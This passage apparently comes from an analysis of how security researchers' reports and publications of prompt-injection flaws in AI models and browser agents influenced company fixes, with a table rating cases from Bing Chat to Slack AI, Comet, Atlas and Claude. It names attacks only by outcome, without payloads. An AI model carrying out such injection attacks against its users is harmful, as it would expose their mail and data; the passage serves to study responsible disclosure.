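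If a company cannot fix a flaw, the researcher can tell users which permissions are dangerous and how the attack works without publishing text that someone could paste into an email. This still helps skilled attackers, but it gives customers enough information to disconnect their mailboxes.

### Applying the influence test

The table applies the earlier test, which considers timing, the company's stated reasons and what it would probably have done anyway. It separates private reports from publication because many companies changed a product before the public knew of the flaw.

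| Decision | Evidence for outside influence | Evidence against | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat limits, 2023 | Alarming press reports days earlier | Microsoft had already blamed long conversations | Press: moderate; exploits: weak |
| Chat with Code removal, 2023 | Rehberger had published the same rule violation | A user's complaint spread hours before | Exploit: weak |
| ChatGPT image check, 2023 | Came about a week after a new post | OpenAI was preparing its GPT store | Publication: moderate |
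| Recall changes and delay, 2024 | Microsoft protected the database that researchers had copied | Regulators and Congress were also applying pressure | Publication: strong |
| Slack AI patch, 2024 | Slack had dismissed the report a day before publication | None known | Publication: strong |
| First Comet fix, 2025 | Came within two days of Brave's report | None known | Private report: strong |
| AWS bulletin, 2025 | Names Rehberger's posts | AWS had already fixed the products | Publication: strong, for the notice only |
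| Small Claude for Chrome pilot, 2025 | Came six days after Brave's post | Anthropic had already built tests and defenses | Weak |
| Atlas retraining, 2025 | Followed two months of criticism | OpenAI credited its own automated attacker | Weak |
| Comment and Control fix | Blocked the command Guan had used | None known | Private report: strong |
| Claude web-fetch limit, 2026 | Removed the function Paul had used | Anthropic said it already knew of the flaw | Timing at most |
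| Atlas closure, 2026 | Came four days after Zenity's post | OpenAI had announced it a month before | None likely |

Outsiders had the clearest effect where a company could make a specific change, such as encrypting a database or blocking a command. In the Slack and Recall cases, publication itself seems to have changed the company's position. In the Comet and Comment and Control cases, the company had acted on a private report before publication, though the prospect of publication may have helped prompt it to act.

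The weaker cases mostly concern how much an agent may do and who may use it. Companies make such decisions for many reasons, including cost, competition and their own tests, so a demonstration's influence is harder to detect even when it exists. An executive who remembers the reaction to Recall may drop a risky feature before anyone outside the company hears of it, leaving no advisory or researcher's timeline to examine.
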